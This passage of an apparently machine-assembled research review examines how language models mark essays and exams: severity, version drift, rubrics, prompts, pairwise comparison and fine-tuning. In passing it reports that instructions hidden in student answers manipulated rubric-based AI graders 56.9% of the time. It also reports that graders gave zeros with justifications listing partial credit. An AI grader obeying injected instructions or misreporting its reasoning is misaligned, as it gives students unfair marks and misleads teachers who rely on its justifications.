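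The rest of the gap could come from local standards, the difference between exams and coursework, or less consistent human marking at one university, which would make any model look worse there. Within a university, the type of assignment did not predict the size of the errors, but only Nottingham had both exams and coursework. A better test would have markers from all three universities mark the same essays. Any differences between their marks would then reflect their standards, and researchers could check which university's markers the models were closest to.

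### Estimating how severe a marker is

Severity is easier to measure when every marker marks every essay, but this is rarely affordable with human markers. For *LLM Judges as Raters*, Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli, an independent researcher, had 12 models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen mark every essay at least three times, for about $460. The models marked 977 Brazilian practice essays for the ENEM, the national exam at the end of secondary school, and 1,400 American school essays from the ASAP collection. Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data, although no outside body timestamped the plan.

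The ENEM rubric has five criteria, each worth 0 to 200 points in steps of 40. To estimate severity, Sunkavalli used a many-facet Rasch model, a standard method for separating the strictness of a rater from the quality of the work:

$$\ln\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \alpha_j - \delta_d - \rho_r - \tau_k$$

The left side is the log of the odds that a marker gives level $k$ instead of the level just below it. These odds rise with the quality of the essay, $\theta_n$, and fall with the severity of the marker, $\alpha_j$, and the difficulty of the criterion, $\delta_d$. The other two terms allow for differences between runs and between levels. The human score has a severity of zero by definition. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most severe model, had a severity of 2.34, so its odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring levels were about a tenth of those for the human score.

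The equation fits the data poorly because marks for different criteria are more alike than it assumes. But every model marked every essay, so simple averages can also be used to compare the models, and they give the same order. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores on the 1,000-point scale, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below. The 219-point gap between them is equivalent to more than one 40-point step on every criterion.

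The human scores came from online practice platforms, with no information about who gave them, so a model that scored 100 points lower may not be too strict. The spread between the models does not depend on those scores, and it can be compared with the difference between human raters on the American essays, each of which had two trained raters. The two raters' averages differed by no more than 1% of the scale, while the models' averages spread over 15 to 33% of it. Eleven models will naturally spread more widely than two people, but after a correction for this, the models still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the raters.

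The usual statistics barely reflect these differences. All 12 models had correlations of between 0.47 and 0.56 with the human ENEM scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick both had a correlation of 0.53, yet their average marks were 149 points apart. QWK ranged from 0.18 to 0.38, but a low value does not show whether strictness is the reason.

Severity also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most severe model on the American essays but only the fourth most severe on the Brazilian ones. Asking for one overall score instead of five changed some models' severity by more than three-quarters of the standard deviation of the human marks. Rewording the English rubric noticeably changed the order of the models, but rewording the Portuguese one did not. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which applied a similar method to hate speech labels, likewise found that models from the same company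 could differ widely in severity.

### Central tendency and halo, checked against two raters

The models' ENEM marks seemed extremely compressed. They averaged 62 points above the human score on the weakest fifth of the essays and 216 points below it on the strongest fifth. As with the psychology assignments, errors in the human scores exaggerate this pattern. Sunkavalli could avoid this problem with the American essays by sorting them by one rater's marks and comparing the models with the other rater, whose errors had not affected the sorting.

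All 11 models still compressed the marks on two of the four sets of essays. Compression was absent on the third set, and on the fourth, a set of long narratives, the models tended to spread the marks out more than the rater did. So central tendency bias does occur, but a school can't assume that a model will show it on a particular task. OpRaise could not run this check because its assignments had only one mark each.

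The result for the halo effect was less clear. To measure it, Sunkavalli removed from each criterion's mark whatever the Rasch model could explain, then calculated how strongly the remainders for different criteria correlated. In the planned comparison, the average correlation was 0.26 for the language models on the Brazilian essays and 0.15 for the human raters on the American ones. This just met the audit's threshold for a larger halo in the language models, but the two groups had used different rubrics.

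When the models marked the same American essays on the same criteria as the raters, the result reversed. On one set of essays, the models' median was 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two raters. On the other, it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. Sunkavalli added this check only after seeing the first result and regards the question as open. There is no good evidence here that models have a stronger halo effect than trained people.

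### New versions mark differently

Schools usually access a model through its developer or a cloud service, which may replace it with a newer version. The audit compared five pairs of older and newer models on the ENEM essays. A positive number means the newer model marked more generously.

| Change of model | Change in average mark (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
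| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would produce. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between marking two year groups of equal ability, the second group would have appeared to do about three-quarters of a standard deviation worse. The two Sonnet updates moved marks in opposite directions, so the effect of one update does not predict the effect of the next. Sonnet 4 also became unavailable to Sunkavalli partway through the study.

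Sunkavalli had predicted that updates would change severity but not agreement with the human scores, so a school watching only QWK would miss the change in severity. But QWK clearly changed in four of the five cases. Correcting for severity was also predicted to change which models ranked highest by QWK, but it did not demonstrably do so. The largest reversal between two models was 0.029, and chance alone could produce one of 0.107. The test was too insensitive to rule out small changes in the ranking.

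### A wrong standard and an unstable one

A marker's standard is unstable if the same essay gets different marks on different occasions. It is wrong if the marks are consistently too high or too low, or if they put essays in the wrong order. Marking an essay several times and averaging the results helps only with instability.

The ENEM results show how little that can achieve. Differences in severity between models had a variance of 4,048, disagreements between models about particular essays and topics had a variance of 3,716, and differences between runs of the same model had a variance of 1,877. The typical distance between a model's mark and the average mark of all the models, after $k$ runs, is therefore

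$$\sqrt{4048 + 3716 + \frac{1877}{k}}$$

This is 98 points for one run and 92 for three, and it can never fall below 88. Much of the variation between runs came from Sunkavalli's temperature setting of 0.7, so a lower temperature would remove it without repeated runs. Even with three runs averaged, the best model came closer to a trained rater than the other rater did on only one of the four sets of American essays. The pattern is starker in the psychology assignments, where Gemini and Claude almost never changed their marks but were still more than 11 marks out on average for the best and worst work.

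Correcting a wrong standard requires human marks. Sunkavalli had each model mark some anchor essays that already had human scores, then subtracted its average error from its marks on other essays. With 10 anchor essays, the models' typical error fell from 191 points to 167, and with 100 it fell to 160, so most of the benefit came from the first 10. The remaining error was mostly disagreement about individual essays, which a single adjustment cannot fix.

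Calibration can reduce the number of wrong pass/fail results but still leave many. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite at first failed 56% of all the essays despite their passing human scores. After calibration on 100 essays, it wrongly failed 10% of all the essays and wrongly passed another 16%, so about a quarter of the students would still have received the wrong result.

A school can check whether a new version of a model marks differently by having both the old and the new version mark a fixed set of essays. With 20 essays, this check had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger changes in the table. Detecting the 19-point change in Opus took about 100 essays. The uncertainty in the average change is $s/\sqrt{m}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the changes on individual essays and $m$ is the number of essays. The smallest $s$ in the audit was 47 points, which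 gives an uncertainty of about 10 points with 20 essays, too much to detect a 19-point change reliably.

To reduce the halo effect, Sunkavalli asked models to mark each criterion in a separate request. Across six cheap models, this cut the median correlation between the remainders from 0.31 to 0.16. The marks for separate criteria became more independent of each other, but the audit did not test whether they also became more accurate.

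Sunkavalli added all three of these tests after registering the plan, so they are weaker evidence than the main results. Severity also changed with the model version, the task and sometimes the wording of the rubric, so a school that changes any of these would need to have the model mark the anchor essays again and calculate a new correction.

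## How much do better rubrics and prompts help?

Correcting a model's severity cannot improve its judgement of individual essays, but better rubrics and prompts might. A rubric written for the task usually brings a model's marks closer to human ones. More elaborate methods have had mixed results, and some have made marking worse.

Marks can move closer for different reasons. Let $b$ be the average difference between the model's marks and the human ones, and $s_d$ the standard deviation of the differences on individual scripts. The mean squared error is then

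$$\text{MSE} = b^2 + s_d^2$$

A prompt that only makes the model more generous changes $b$, while $s_d$ falls if the model gets better at telling which answers deserve marks. A smaller $s_d$ still does not prove that the model is following the rubric, because it could be moving closer to the human marker's habits rather than the written criteria.

### Adding a rubric

Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models*, tested the simplest change, giving the model the rubric. In the exam, second-year computing students wrote Linux commands for 16 exercises. Three instructors marked all 1,200 answers very consistently (intraclass correlation 0.949). Their rubric listed acceptable alternative commands and the marks to deduct for common mistakes.

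Four models marked the same answers with and without this rubric, and both prompts included course materials. The researchers say the prompt without the rubric lacked the correct answer, but the version they print includes it. If they used that version, the experiment measures the effect of adding the rubric to a prompt that already contains the correct answer.

The table shows the models' agreement with the instructors and how far, on average, their marks were from the instructors'. Each question was worth between 0.25 and 1.25 marks.

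| Model | Agreement, no rubric | Agreement, rubric | Difference, no rubric | Difference, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 0.829 | 0.888 | −0.057 | −0.014 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.809 | 0.863 | −0.070 | −0.039 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.779 | 0.847 | −0.070 | −0.016 |
| GLM 5 | 0.793 | 0.844 | −0.093 | −0.051 |

All four models were too harsh without the rubric and less so with it. They also got better at telling the answers apart, as shown by higher agreement on a type of intraclass correlation that ignores consistent differences in severity. This is fairly good evidence that the models followed the rubric, because they could not have guessed the exact deductions. A direct test would check whether the models deducted the listed number of marks for each listed mistake, but the researchers do not report one.

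The researchers conclude that the rubric mattered more than the choice of model, which is true of the four similarly capable models they tested. They also conclude that agreement falls as the commands get more complex, but their figures don't show this clearly. With the rubric, Claude and GLM agreed least with the instructors on the second-easiest of four levels, and Gemini's agreement varied only between 0.880 and 0.894.

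Lin found that removing the criteria made no measurable difference as long as the graders had the official answer, but that experiment used model-written answers and had no human marks. Even in that experiment, the average gap between the highest and lowest mark for the same answer rose from 12.2% to 14.5% of full marks when the criteria were removed. The Linux rubric also contained information that a single correct command does not, such as how many marks to deduct for a missing option.

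*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) compares models' marks with those of two human graders for each of 570 students in a practical computer vision exam. The standard prompt contained a rubric, a reference solution, marking guidelines and a breakdown of the marks. Removing the guidelines or the breakdown changed Gemini Flash-Lite's average error by at most 0.12 marks out of 35. Removing the reference solution increased the error by about 0.8 marks and turned slight under-marking into over-marking. So once a model has a rubric and a solution, further detail may add little.

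Law exams provide more evidence that rubrics help. In *SoK*, a review of methods for marking written legal answers, Nagl (2026) concludes that a rubric written for the task does more than anything else to bring a model's marks closer to human ones. Cope and others studied 205 scripts from four US law-school exams. GPT-5's marks correlated with the professor's at 0.78 to 0.93 when it had the professor's rubric, and at 0.66 to 0.80 with a bare prompt. In another study, *GradeLegal*, adding both a sample solution and a marking scheme raised GPT-5's QWK from 0.31 to 0.60 in German criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law. The same additions lowered GPT-5.1's agreement, so a school can't assume that a good rubric will help every model.

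A rubric alone could not fix some errors in the Linux exam, because the grader needed to see the student's earlier answers and each prompt contained only one question. Suppose a student names a folder "copies" in one exercise, where the sample solution uses "backup", and then correctly uses "copies" in the next. The models sometimes deducted marks in the second exercise because the name did not match the solution. Under a related rule in German exam law, examiners may not penalise a mistake again when a later step is wrong only because of it. Nagl found no study that had tested whether an automatic grader of legal answers follows this rule.

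### Asking for stricter or more generous marking

*LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* compared two ways of applying the same rubric. The baseline policy required explicit evidence and complete justification. The liberal policy allowed credit for valid ideas in imperfect notation, but not for unwritten reasoning. Six model configurations marked about 28 scripts from a university discrete mathematics exam under each policy.

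The liberal policy reduced the average error in the total mark for all six models. The error fell from 12.66 to 8.00 marks for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 18.39 to 13.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Gemini's correlation with the human totals fell too, from 0.58 to 0.34. With 28 scripts, a correlation of 0.58 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.26 to 0.78, so the fall could be due to chance. Still, there is little sign that Gemini got better at distinguishing strong scripts from weak ones.

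The researchers added the liberal policy because the baseline had marked too harshly in preliminary runs, so a more generous prompt was likely to reduce the error. They consider both policies legitimate readings of the rubric. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* therefore shows that the liberal policy brought marks closer to those of one exam's human markers, but not that it made the model follow the rubric better.

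Habibullah and colleagues found that strict instructions can make models mark much less accurately. They told models to act as a harsh teaching assistant, to give the minimum defensible score for faulty work, and never to give partial credit if the code did not run. Under a neutral prompt, 17 open models had average errors of 2.85 to 7.49 marks out of 35. Under the strict prompt, 14 of them had average errors of at least 8 marks, and three gave nearly everyone zero. For comparison, the two human graders differed by 2.61 marks on average.

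Changing "harsh" to "fair" while keeping the two rules made little difference, so the rules caused the problem rather than the tone. A ban on partial credit contradicts a rubric that awards it, so a model that obeys the ban has to break the rubric. The justifications also did not always match the marks. In two runs that the researchers checked by hand, 20% and 43% of the submissions given a zero had a justification that listed partial credit.

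Stronger commercial models did better, but their marks still moved further from the human marks. GPT-5.5's average error rose from 2.43 to 4.43, and Claude Opus 5's from 3.54 to 5.17.

On a machine learning exam with 1,038 students, the same strict prompt made seven of the 17 open models more accurate. Most of the models had been too generous on this exam, so the added harshness partly cancelled the error. A lenient prompt cut GPT-5.4's error on the computer vision exam from 4.69 to 2.69 marks, because nearly all of that error had been under-marking. On the machine learning exam, the lenient prompt raised GPT-5.4's error from 4.30 to 8.30 marks out of about 65. These prompts mostly changed $b$ in the equation above, and the best setting depended on the exam.

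Instructions can also have too little effect. In the swapped-reference experiment, telling GPT-4o to use only the reference barely helped when the reference was plausible but false.

### Finding the evidence before giving the mark

A model that reads a long answer and gives one mark may overlook a criterion. One remedy is to mark each criterion in a separate request, which made the criterion marks less alike in Sunkavalli's audit. In *AutoSCORE*, Wang, Ding and colleagues present a system, developed mainly at the University of Georgia, that uses two requests instead. The first asks a model to record the evidence for each criterion in a fixed format. The second gives the model this record, the rubric and the original answer, and asks for the mark.

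Their example is a school science question about which of several plastics stretches most and how to improve the experiment. The marks depend on a valid conclusion, improvements to the design, and improvements to the validity of the results. A conclusion with two improvements earns 3 marks. A conclusion with one improvement, or two improvements without a conclusion, earns 2. A conclusion or one improvement alone earns 1.

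A student concluded that plastic B stretched most, and suggested stating the kind of plastic and how much weight hung from each clamp. AutoSCORE recorded a valid conclusion, one design improvement (the weight) and no validity improvements, and gave 2 marks. It left out the suggestion about the kind of plastic. If that counted as an improvement, the student should have received 3. A teacher can easily notice the omission from the record, but the record doesn't show why the model made it.

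The researchers compared AutoSCORE with a single request on 6,656 answers from American pupils. The table shows the QWK with human marks, first for the single request and then for AutoSCORE.

| Task and number of components | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, 1 | 0.681, 0.743 | 0.087, 0.063 | 0.704, 0.660 |
| Science, 3 | 0.701, 0.717 | 0.150, 0.261 | 0.533, 0.504 |
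| English, 4 | 0.540, 0.629 | 0.354, 0.447 | 0.422, 0.490 |
| Essays, 5 | 0.251, 0.344 | 0.135, 0.193 | 0.428, 0.575 |

Agreement improved in nine of the twelve cases, including all six on the tasks with four or five components. On the biology task, where the marker mostly counts key points, both Llama models did worse. The researchers suggest that errors in the record may outweigh the benefits when the task is simple. Splitting the task also didn't make up for a weak model, since Llama 8B with AutoSCORE still agreed with human markers far less than GPT-4o did without it.

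AutoSCORE also has a more direct check of rubric adherence than the other methods here, because two annotators identified the same components by hand in a sample of the science and biology answers. On 258 science answers, the model correctly judged whether there was a valid conclusion 89.9% of the time. It counted the validity improvements correctly in 89.5% of those answers, but the design improvements in only 71.7%. It found the right number of key points in 85.9% of 370 biology answers. The model usually applied the criteria correctly, but it miscounted design improvements in over a quarter of the science answers, which is a high error rate if students' marks depend on it.

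The check does not establish that the mark follows from the record. The second request also includes the student's answer, so the model could ignore the record and mark from its general impression. For the plastics question, a simple formula could replace the second request:

$$\text{mark} = c + \min(i, 2)$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the conclusion is valid and 0 otherwise, and $i$ is the number of improvements. Applying this formula with ordinary software would ensure that the mark followed from the record. Nagl likewise recommends that software, not the model, add up the points, partly because models make mistakes in addition. Calculating marks this way would not work for essay criteria that call for an overall judgement.

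### When extra structure does not help

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the US research organisation RAND, compared five methods:

- **Single rubric:** the model gets the rubric and the answer in one prompt and gives a mark.
- **Metaprompting:** a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- **List of items:** the model checks for each required item in a separate request, and software adds up the results.
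- **Criteria decomposition:** a model divides the rubric into criteria and subcriteria, and software works out a weight for each.
- **Prompt optimisation:** a program called DSPy tries different prompts and keeps the one with the smallest error on practice answers.

Only one of the four test collections was student work. It contained 235 argumentative essays by American pupils aged about 11 to 18, which experts had marked from 1 to 6 for overall quality. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the scale. The researchers did not use the list-of-items method on the essays.

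| Model | Single rubric | Metaprompting | Decomposition | Prompt optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.6 | 13.7 | 18.0 | 13.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.4 | 13.1 | 13.6 | 20.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.8 | 12.8 | 14.2 | 31.9 |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.5 | 15.5 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.9 | 15.2 | 16.7 | 30.0 |

None of the alternatives clearly beat the single rubric. Rewriting it in more detail made little difference for most models, decomposition usually increased the error, and prompt optimisation more than doubled the error for three of the five models.

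Better models account for the 9 to 25 percentage point reduction in errors that RAND's summary attributes to the single rubric. The graders in the comparison also had a rubric, but they were weaker models (Prometheus and GPT-4.1 nano), so the result doesn't measure the benefit of having a rubric. The tests used AI-written text, not essays.

The poor result for decomposition is consistent with AutoSCORE's gains because the two methods treat the rubric differently. AutoSCORE looks for things that the rubric already names and leaves the rubric's own rules in place. Graders using RAND's essay rubric make one overall judgement, but the decomposition replaced this with criteria written by a language model and weights that were not in the rubric. A grader could apply those criteria perfectly and still depart from the original rubric. Nagl cites other work in which model-written rubrics did worse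 than expert ones and a model's elaborations of human rubrics lowered agreement.

Prompt optimisation probably failed because one language model had written the practice answers and another had marked them. Dev and colleagues suspect that the program fitted the prompt to these artificial answers. Their result is weak evidence of what would happen with real answers and expert marks.

The list-of-items method seemed to help some models on a biology test with long lists of required points. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26.3% to 15.5%, but GPT-4.1's rose from 12.0% to 14.4%. A smaller or weaker model may lose track of a long list that a stronger one can handle in a single request. But most of these differences were within the margin of error, and a language model had written the answers being marked.

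### Revising the rubric after disagreements

Experienced examiners often learn what a rubric leaves out by discussing answers on which they disagree. GradeHITL imitates this. Li, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Automated Grading with Human-in-the-Loop*, tested it on 1,376 answers that mathematics teachers had given to six questions about teaching. Experts had marked each answer on a three-point scale. The system works as follows:

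1. GPT-4o marks a set of practice answers with the original rubric, and software picks out those on which it disagrees with the experts.
2. The model writes questions about the rubric, for example about the meaning of a technical term.
3. A human expert answers the questions that came up where the model was least confident. A language model answers the rest.
4. The system discards questions and answers that do not lead to correct marks on a separate set of answers.
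5. The model studies its mistakes alongside the remaining answers and adds new rules to the rubric. It leaves the original criteria unchanged.
6. The system tries several revised rubrics and keeps the ones that agree best with the experts.

The table compares GradeHITL with a plain prompt and two automatic methods that revise the prompt without expert input. The figures are averages over the six questions, measured on answers not used during revision.

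| Method | Exact agreement | QWK |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 62.2% | 0.555 |
| APO, automatic revision | 75.5% | 0.678 |
| GradeOpt, automatic revision | 79.5% | 0.740 |
| GradeHITL | 82.0% | 0.765 |

Most of the gain came from learning from the experts' marks, and the automatic methods did this too. Each question had only about 46 test answers, so GradeHITL's lead of 2.5 percentage points over GradeOpt amounts to about one more correct mark per question. On one of the six questions, GradeHITL's QWK was slightly lower than GradeOpt's. It is therefore unclear how much the expert's answers helped.

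The larger gain over the plain prompt is harder to dismiss and suggests that the original rubrics left out part of the experts' standard. Whether this counts as better rubric adherence depends on the new rules. A rule that explains a vague term helps the grader apply the rubric as its author intended. But if the experts tended to reward longer answers, the system could turn that into a rule too, and agreement with them would still rise. A teacher can read the rules and delete any that don't belong, because they are written in plain language, unlike changes to a model's weights.

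A rule that a teacher adds halfway through marking is unfair to students whose work the model has already marked. Nagl's solution is to number each version of the rubric and, after a correction, re-mark every earlier script on the criteria that changed.

### Comparing answers in pairs

Some assessments do without rubric scores. In comparative judgement, a judge reads two answers and picks the better one. After many such choices, a statistical model gives each answer a value, $\theta$, that best explains who won. A common version is

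$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}}$$

If A's value is 1 higher than B's, A should win about 73% of the time. Only the difference between the values matters, so adding 10 to every $\theta$ would not change these probabilities. Comparing essays avoids the problem of severity, because a harsh marker and a generous one who rank the essays in the same order make the same choices. But because the values are only relative, the assessors cannot tell from the ranking whether any essay deserves a pass. To find out, they would have to add essays with known grades, much like the anchor essays used to correct severity.

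*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a large advantage for comparing answers in pairs over scoring them with a rubric. Language models wrote answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, and practising attorneys judged them both ways. The order from the attorneys' comparisons had an average rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, compared with 0.150 for their rubric scores. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, Nagl reports a much smaller advantage, with correlations of 0.38 for pairs and 0.20 for the rubric.

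Nagl points out that the test favoured comparison. The prompts that produced the three levels made an answer better or worse in every respect, so an overall impression was enough to rank the answers. Real students are more likely to do well on one issue and miss another. Nobody had checked the rubrics against marked answers either. On the US law exams, where the scripts came from students, GPT-5 did no better when it used the professor's rubric to compare pairs of scripts than when it used the rubric to mark them directly.

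Schools already use AI for such comparisons. No More Marking, a company that runs comparative judgement assessments, introduced AI judges around April 2025. A year later, its director of education and its chief executive reported in *The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026) that the AI judges agree with human judges on 82–83% of pairs of children's creative writing, while two humans agree on about 85%. Christodoulou reads the biggest disagreements after each assessment, and reports that most come from people pressing the wrong button or struggling with bad handwriting.

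This is a provider's account of its own product, and it gives no sample sizes for these figures. The agreement rate depends on which essays the judges compare, because almost anyone can choose between a very good essay and a very bad one. The company also reports that its AI judges' scores rise with children's age along the curve it expects from earlier research. But older children usually write more, so a judge that relied heavily on length might produce a similar curve. Christodoulou and Wheadon themselves use essay length as an example of something an AI could measure reliably without measuring quality.

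When a judge compares pairs of answers without criteria, agreement on which is better doesn't show that it follows the rubric. Suppose one student writes that oxidation is "gain of oxygen" and another that it is "loss of electrons". Under the lower-secondary mark scheme from the earlier example, only the first is certain to get the mark. A judge asked only to pick the better answer might well choose the second, because it hasn't been told to put the curriculum before its own knowledge of chemistry. Comparison suits creative writing better because there is no prescribed answer.

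### Are rubrics easier to audit?

Nagl argues that rubrics should remain the default for exams, even where comparing answers with each other ranks them better. A rubric sets the standard in advance, and a record of how the grader applied each criterion gives the student something specific to challenge. German exam law entitles candidates to the essential reasons for their grade. Telling a student that one script was better than another does not provide those reasons, and a script's rank may change when other students' work is added to the comparison.

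Christodoulou suggests that human markers may be as opaque as AI ones. That weakens the case for preferring human markers, but not the case for a written standard, which an outsider can use to check either. A judge could also combine the two methods by comparing a student's script with anchor scripts and giving a reason for each criterion, though Nagl found no tests of this on legal answers.

A mark that is easy to audit can still be wrong, for example when the model quotes a passage that does not meet the criterion. Rubrics do not stop manipulation either. In one set of attacks that Nagl cites, instructions hidden in the answers succeeded 56.9% of the time on average against graders that used rubrics.

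A rubric can also miss the error that matters most. In a study that Nagl reviews, Karp and others gave an LLM judge the official criteria and the correct legal analysis for a Polish exam in public procurement law. The LLM gave three AI-written judgments between 85 and 90 points out of 100. The exam committee had failed all three for fundamental legal errors, scoring them between 8 and 37. Nagl recommends that a rubric state in advance which errors should outweigh everything else, but nobody has tested whether such a rule would have changed the LLM's marks.

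## How much does changing the model help?

Fine-tuning, unlike rewriting a prompt, changes the model's weights. It trains the model on further examples, which for marking are usually students' answers with the marks people gave them. This often brings the model's marks much closer to human ones, but it is less clear that it makes the model follow the rubric.

### How an adapter works

During fine-tuning, the model reads a question, a rubric and a student's answer, and predicts the mark. Software then adjusts the weights to make the human marker's mark more likely, and repeats this for all the examples. Adjusting billions of weights takes a lot of computer memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids this by freezing the original weights and training a small addition, called an adapter. If $W$ is a table of weights with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the model uses

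$$W' = W + BA^{\top}$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows, $A$ has $k$ rows, and both have only $r$ columns. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. If $d$ and $k$ are 4,096 and $r$ is 32, these contain about 262,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. *Semantic Grading of Written Answers in Low-Resource Language Bangla* (2026) also stored the frozen weights at lower precision, which let the researchers train a grader with 8 billion parameters on ordinary graphics cards.

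Fine-tuning a model can improve its marking substantially. Habibullah and colleagues trained adapters for five open models on about 3,900 marked examples from their two computing exams. All five models were significantly worse than a human grader before training, but matched or beat a human grader on both exams afterwards. An adapter trained on one exam also improved marking on the other.

### Training on the hard answers

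Many marked answers are easy, so a model may learn little from them. *Learning from Scoring Disagreements* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes CEM-FT, a method that gives the model extra training on hard ones. First, a fully fine-tuned model and a model given only three marked examples in its prompt each mark all the training answers. An answer counts as hard if the gap between the two models' marks, or between the fine-tuned model's mark and the human mark, is larger than the average gap plus one to two standard deviations. The researchers then train a LoRA adapter for the fine-tuned model on the hard answers alone.

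The table shows the QWK for Qwen3-4B on two collections of short answers.

| Test | Three examples in the prompt | Fine-tuned | CEM-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciEntsBank, new answers | 0.421 | 0.748 | 0.767 |
| SciEntsBank, new questions | 0.435 | 0.576 | 0.584 |
| SciEntsBank, new subject areas | 0.324 | 0.618 | 0.631 |
| Beetle, new answers | 0.555 | 0.763 | 0.790 |
| Beetle, new questions | 0.555 | 0.655 | 0.655 |

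(The paper prints identical prompt-only results for both Beetle tests, so one set is probably a copying mistake.)

Nearly all of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning. On the third collection, Mohler, which is marked from 0 to 5, CEM-FT reduced a smaller model's average error from 0.42 to 0.40 on new answers and made almost no difference on new questions. Chen and colleagues report that CEM-FT beat every other method on new SciEntsBank questions, but Qwen3-8B with ordinary fine-tuning had a higher QWK (0.631). They also compared CEM-FT only with models that had no second round of training, so an adapter trained on the same number of randomly chosen answers might have helped just as much.

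Some "hard" answers may have the wrong human mark, and extra training on those would teach the model the marker's mistakes. But the method could also pick out answers affected by local marking rules. If examiners always reject "no air", a fine-tuned grader may have learned to reject it while the prompted grader still accepts it, and the method would flag the answer because the two graders disagree. Chen and colleagues did not check whether this happens.

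### Does a trained grader still read the mark scheme?

Fine-tuning also made Habibullah and colleagues' models much less sensitive to harsh prompts. Such prompts raised the average error of some models without fine-tuning by up to 20 marks, but changed the fine-tuned models' error by at most 0.32. This lower sensitivity helps when the prompt forbids partial credit that the rubric awards. However, a model that has learned what marks these markers usually give may be less responsive to the whole prompt, including the rubric. To find out, researchers have to change the rubric and check whether the marks change accordingly.

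Wu and colleagues train graders with a method called EDIT, which starts from the model's wrong attempts at marking. In each attempt, EDIT finds a step that moved the model's expected mark away from the correct one, and has the model rewrite only that step and continue from there. If a continuation reaches the correct mark, the repaired reasoning becomes a training example. A second stage uses reinforcement learning to reward marks close to the human one and penalise reasoning during which the expected mark strays too far.

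The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on answers to GCSE-level biology questions. They then edited the mark schemes, calculated how much each mark should change, and divided the actual change in the model's mark by that amount. A result of 1 means the model followed the edit fully. The last two columns show the results when each creditable point became worth 1.5 or 2 times as much. These columns exclude answers the model gave zero marks.

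| Training | QWK, familiar questions | QWK, new questions | Response to 1.5 times | Response to 2 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.701 | 0.524 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Reinforcement learning on marks | 0.727 | 0.535 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| EDIT, first stage | 0.738 | 0.548 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| EDIT, both stages | 0.754 | 0.575 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning improved the models' agreement with the examiners but not their response to the edited scheme, so better agreement after training is not good evidence that a model follows the rubric more closely. EDIT improved both, but even its best version made only about a third of the required change. Wu and colleagues think the models still rely on counting points. On questions marked by levels, where the edits changed the mark for each level, every version, including the untrained one, made almost all of the required change.

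These edits changed how many marks an answer was worth but not which answers were right, so they don't show whether training would help a grading model accept "gain of oxygen" when it knows a broader definition.

### Training a model to give reasons

*Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* (Do, Ryu and Lee, 2025) trains a small model to explain its marks. In its method, RaDME, a large teacher model, Llama 3.1 70B, reads an American school essay together with the human marks for qualities such as content and organisation, and writes a one-sentence reason for each mark. The small model, T5-large (770 million parameters), then learns to produce the mark followed by the reason.

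When T5 learned to give each mark before its reason, its QWK averaged 0.711 across the qualities. The average was 0.682 when it learned to write the reason first, and 0.664 when it learned to give marks without reasons. Learning to write reasons therefore helped T5 to mark, even when each reason came after the mark. Llama's average was only 0.401 when it was asked to mark the essays itself.

This does not make the reasons faithful, because the teacher model was explaining marks it had been given. When it received a 2 for organisation, it had to justify a 2, and it might have justified a 4 just as fluently. T5 learned to imitate these explanations, and it also writes its own after the mark. Do and colleagues suggest that the training leads T5 to choose marks it can justify, but the reasons may simply have given T5 more to learn from in each essay.

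The researchers had GPT-4o compare 1,000 of T5's reasons with the teacher's. It rated T5's as at least equally accurate in 66.7% of cases. The researchers did not alter the essays to see whether the mark and the reason changed together. RaDME's reasons are consistent with its marks by design, but there is no evidence yet that the reasons explain the marks. A simple first check would be to give the teacher wrong marks and see whether its reasons become less convincing.

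### Turning memory down

Two other methods directly change how much a model relies on its memory. Their papers report tests on tasks such as answering questions and recalling facts, but none on marking.

The first works on feed-forward networks, the parts of a language model that seem to store much of its knowledge. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, found that some of these networks in the middle and later layers of Llama 3 8B were more active when its answer contradicted an accurate passage. ParamMute sets the output of eight of them to zero and then fine-tunes the model to answer from the passage. Part of the training minimises

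$$\max\bigl(0,\; \gamma - \log P(y \mid q, c) + \log P(y \mid q)\bigr)$$

where $y$ is the correct answer, $q$ the question and $c$ the passage. This is zero only when the passage makes the correct answer more likely by at least the margin $\gamma$.

The table gives averages over six sets of questions on which the model's own answer conflicted with an accurate passage.

| Method | Answers matching the passage (%) | Answers matching memory (%) |
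|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 63.4 | 10.9 |
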